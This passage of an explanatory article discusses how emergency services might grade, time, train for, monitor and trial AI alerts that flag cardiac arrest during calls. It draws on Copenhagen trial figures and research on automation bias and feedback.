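| "Arrest likely" (passes the stricter threshold) | 697 | 672 | 51% |
| "Arrest possible" (passes only the trial's threshold) | 247 | 3,694 | 6% |

The service could then send an immediate full response for the first grade and ask about breathing for the second. Dispatchers would see "likely" on only about a quarter of alerts, and half of those would be correct.

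Other evidence suggests that people may ignore the grade. Dispatchers in the Swedish trial followed high- and low-confidence suggestions almost equally often, and the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from displaying the AI's confidence. Each grade probably needs its own instruction, because with only a change of colour the call-taker has to work out what to do.

A stricter threshold would remove the weaker alerts. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that developers should make the software more specific so that its alerts are more relevant. A better model could do this without missing more arrests, but a stricter threshold on the same model would miss the 247 arrests in the second row. No trial appears to have compared call-takers' responses at different thresholds.

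Delaying the alert has a similar trade-off. If the screen had shown an alert only when the dispatcher had not already chosen the full response, Copenhagen dispatchers would have seen about two thirds fewer messages, but only about one in 29 of the rest would have been correct. Such a message would work better as a prompt to ask one more question than as a diagnosis. Delay also uses up the alert's time advantage, because alerts come an average of 20 seconds before dispatchers recognize the problem themselves.

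### Recording the call-taker's own judgement first

A service could ask call-takers to record their own judgment before they see the software's alert. This is one form of "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Chen and Ma cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos which reports that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. No one appears to have tried it in emergency calls, where holding back a correct alert until the call-taker has recorded a judgment could delay help for the patient.

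An easier way is to use the call record. Call-takers already enter the type of problem, so the system could save the latest entry when an alert appears. This would show whether the alert changed the call-taker's mind, and in which direction, although it would not make anyone think harder. Rosbach and colleagues could count the judgements that AI advice had corrected or made wrong only because they knew what each participant had thought without it.

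### Training with deliberate errors

Warning people about automation bias has had limited effects. In Skitka's experiment, it reduced commission errors (following a wrong alert) but not omission errors (missing a problem the system didn't flag). Practice may work better than warnings. Trainees could handle simulated calls in which some alerts are false, the software misses some cardiac arrests and the system sometimes goes down without warning. Calls in which an arrest triggers no alert would matter most, because warnings did not reduce omission errors. No published study seems to have tested such training for call-takers.

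Nashville's emergency centre already has a suitable training platform. In Chen and Ma's system, generative AI plays callers over ordinary telephone equipment, with 57 types of incident and 100 combinations of age, emotional state, language ability and other traits. Over six months, 190 people used it in 1,120 sessions. Scores fell by 6.7 percentage points for each one-unit increase in difficulty on the researchers' scale. When the feedback began to mention what trainees had done well, the share who finished the most difficult sessions rose from 76% to 89%.

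Chen and Ma did not measure whether the training improved performance on real calls. Their system had no access to live calls, and they leave this question to future research. They used the 1,244 real calls in their evaluation only to test how accurately the software scores a call. The simulated calls did not include AI alerts, although a centre could add them.

In 28% of the error reports in the Nashville data, the recording showed that the trainee had made the mistake and the system had been right. Trainees disputed more results as the calls became harder. When call-takers say that alerts are wrong, a service should therefore check the recordings before it adjusts a threshold.

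### Feedback on what happened to the patient

Call-takers can learn when to trust an alert only if they find out whether it was correct. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of them. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice and no feedback.

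| Experiments | Human and AI together, against the better of the two (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The estimates suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, which may be why research on explanations has had mixed results. The evidence is tentative because both intervals for feedback include zero and none of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback.

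Dispatchers have difficulty learning from emergency calls which kinds of alert to trust. If 50 dispatchers had shared the visible Copenhagen alerts equally, each would have seen about 52 in 16 months, including 9 correct ones. That is too few to learn from, even with a report on every patient. Berger and colleagues add that delayed or unreliable feedback hinders learning.

A centre could get around this by pooling cases. The ambulance crew usually knows within minutes of arrival whether the patient's heart had stopped, and the call-taker could hear its finding during the same shift. Once a month, staff could listen to short call extracts covering several correct alerts, false alerts and missed arrests and, before hearing the outcome, decide what they would have done.

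### What a service should monitor

To see whether call-takers use alerts well, a service has to classify every call by whether an alert appeared, what the call-taker did and what was wrong with the patient. The next table includes the figures Blomberg and colleagues published, with visible and hidden alerts combined. "Acted" means the dispatcher recognized the arrest or, if there was no arrest, sent the full response.

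| | Arrest, acted | Arrest, did not act | No arrest, acted | No arrest, did not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 600: correct action | 54: missed arrest, and under-reliance if the alert was visible | 2,764: possible commission error | 1,519: correct rejection |
| No alert | Not published: the call-taker caught an arrest the software missed | Not published: possible omission error | Not published: the call-taker's own false suspicion | Not published: correct |

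Services are most likely to neglect the lower row, because nothing on the screen draws attention to those calls. To find the missed arrests in it, a service must link its call records to ambulance records or a cardiac arrest registry. It must also record whether the software was running, so that it does not count an outage as a negative result.

A single override rate would hide most of this information. In the upper row, the dispatchers' decisions differed from the software's in 1,573 of 4,937 calls (32%). Obeying every alert would reduce this figure to zero without improving judgement. Two separate rates are more useful. Dispatchers failed to recognize 8% of the correctly flagged arrests (54/654), and this rate should be as low as possible. They sent a lesser response to 35% of the falsely flagged calls (1,519/4,283), and this rate should be higher if the patients did not need urgent help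 for another reason.

Average response times can mislead too. The 20 seconds between an alert and recognition in Copenhagen cover only the arrests that dispatchers recognized. If dispatchers began to miss more of the difficult arrests, those calls would drop out of the calculation and the average could improve. A better measure is the share of all arrests in which the caller started compressions within a set time, such as three minutes. The service should also record the time from the alert to the next question about breathing, and from the alert to dispatch, to show where time is lost.

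Measuring how well the software works for each group of callers takes a long time. Suppose one language group accounts for a tenth of the cardiac arrests, or 111 over a period like the Copenhagen trial. If the software misses 15% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 22%. The service would probably notice if the miss rate were twice as high in this group as in others, but not if it were a third higher. Several services would have to combine their records to find smaller differences. Meanwhile, reviewers could listen to the call for every missed arrest in the group.

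### A trial that includes false alerts and silent calls

The Copenhagen trial randomized only flagged calls and left out false alerts, so a new trial should count every call. Whole centres could alternate between two-week periods with and without alerts, in random order. A sign on the screen would show call-takers which period they were in, because the absence of an alert can reassure them only if they believe the software is monitoring the call. During the periods without alerts, the software would still record the alerts it would have shown.

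Researchers could then compare like with like.

| What the software concluded | Patient's condition | Comparison between "on" and "off" periods |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Arrest | Do call-takers recognize more arrests and start CPR sooner? |
| Alert | No arrest | Do they send more needless responses or start more needless CPR? |
| No alert | Arrest | Do they miss more arrests when the silence is visible? |
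| No alert | No arrest | Do calls become longer or shorter, and do responses change? |

The number of calls needed follows from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂, each group needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

calls. In Copenhagen, 64.5% of falsely flagged calls received the full response. Detecting a rise to 69.5% would take about 1,380 false alerts in each group, which the service would collect in 10 months. Silent arrests are much scarcer. If call-takers normally recognize half of them, an assumed figure, detecting a fall to 40% would take 384 in each group. At about 166 every 16 months, Copenhagen alone would need six years, while five centres of its size could finish in 15 months. Randomizing periods instead of calls would increase all these numbers somewhat.

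Simulated calls could provide answers sooner, because researchers can make silent arrests as common as they like without endangering a patient. Meischke, Painter and colleagues (2016), in *Protocol*, set a precedent with a randomized study of simulated telephone calls as training for 911 dispatchers. Call-takers who know they are in a simulation may be more alert than usual, so good results would not prove that the design is safe for real callers, but bad results would be a reason to change it before any live trial.

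The live trial could also compare designs by giving some centres the plain message and others a question prompt. As in Copenhagen, reviewers of the recordings should not know which version the call-taker saw. An independent board should be able to stop the trial if call-takers begin to miss more silent arrests. The researchers should publish their planned outcomes and analysis plan before the first call. Blomberg and colleagues registered their trial in August 2019, almost a year after it began.
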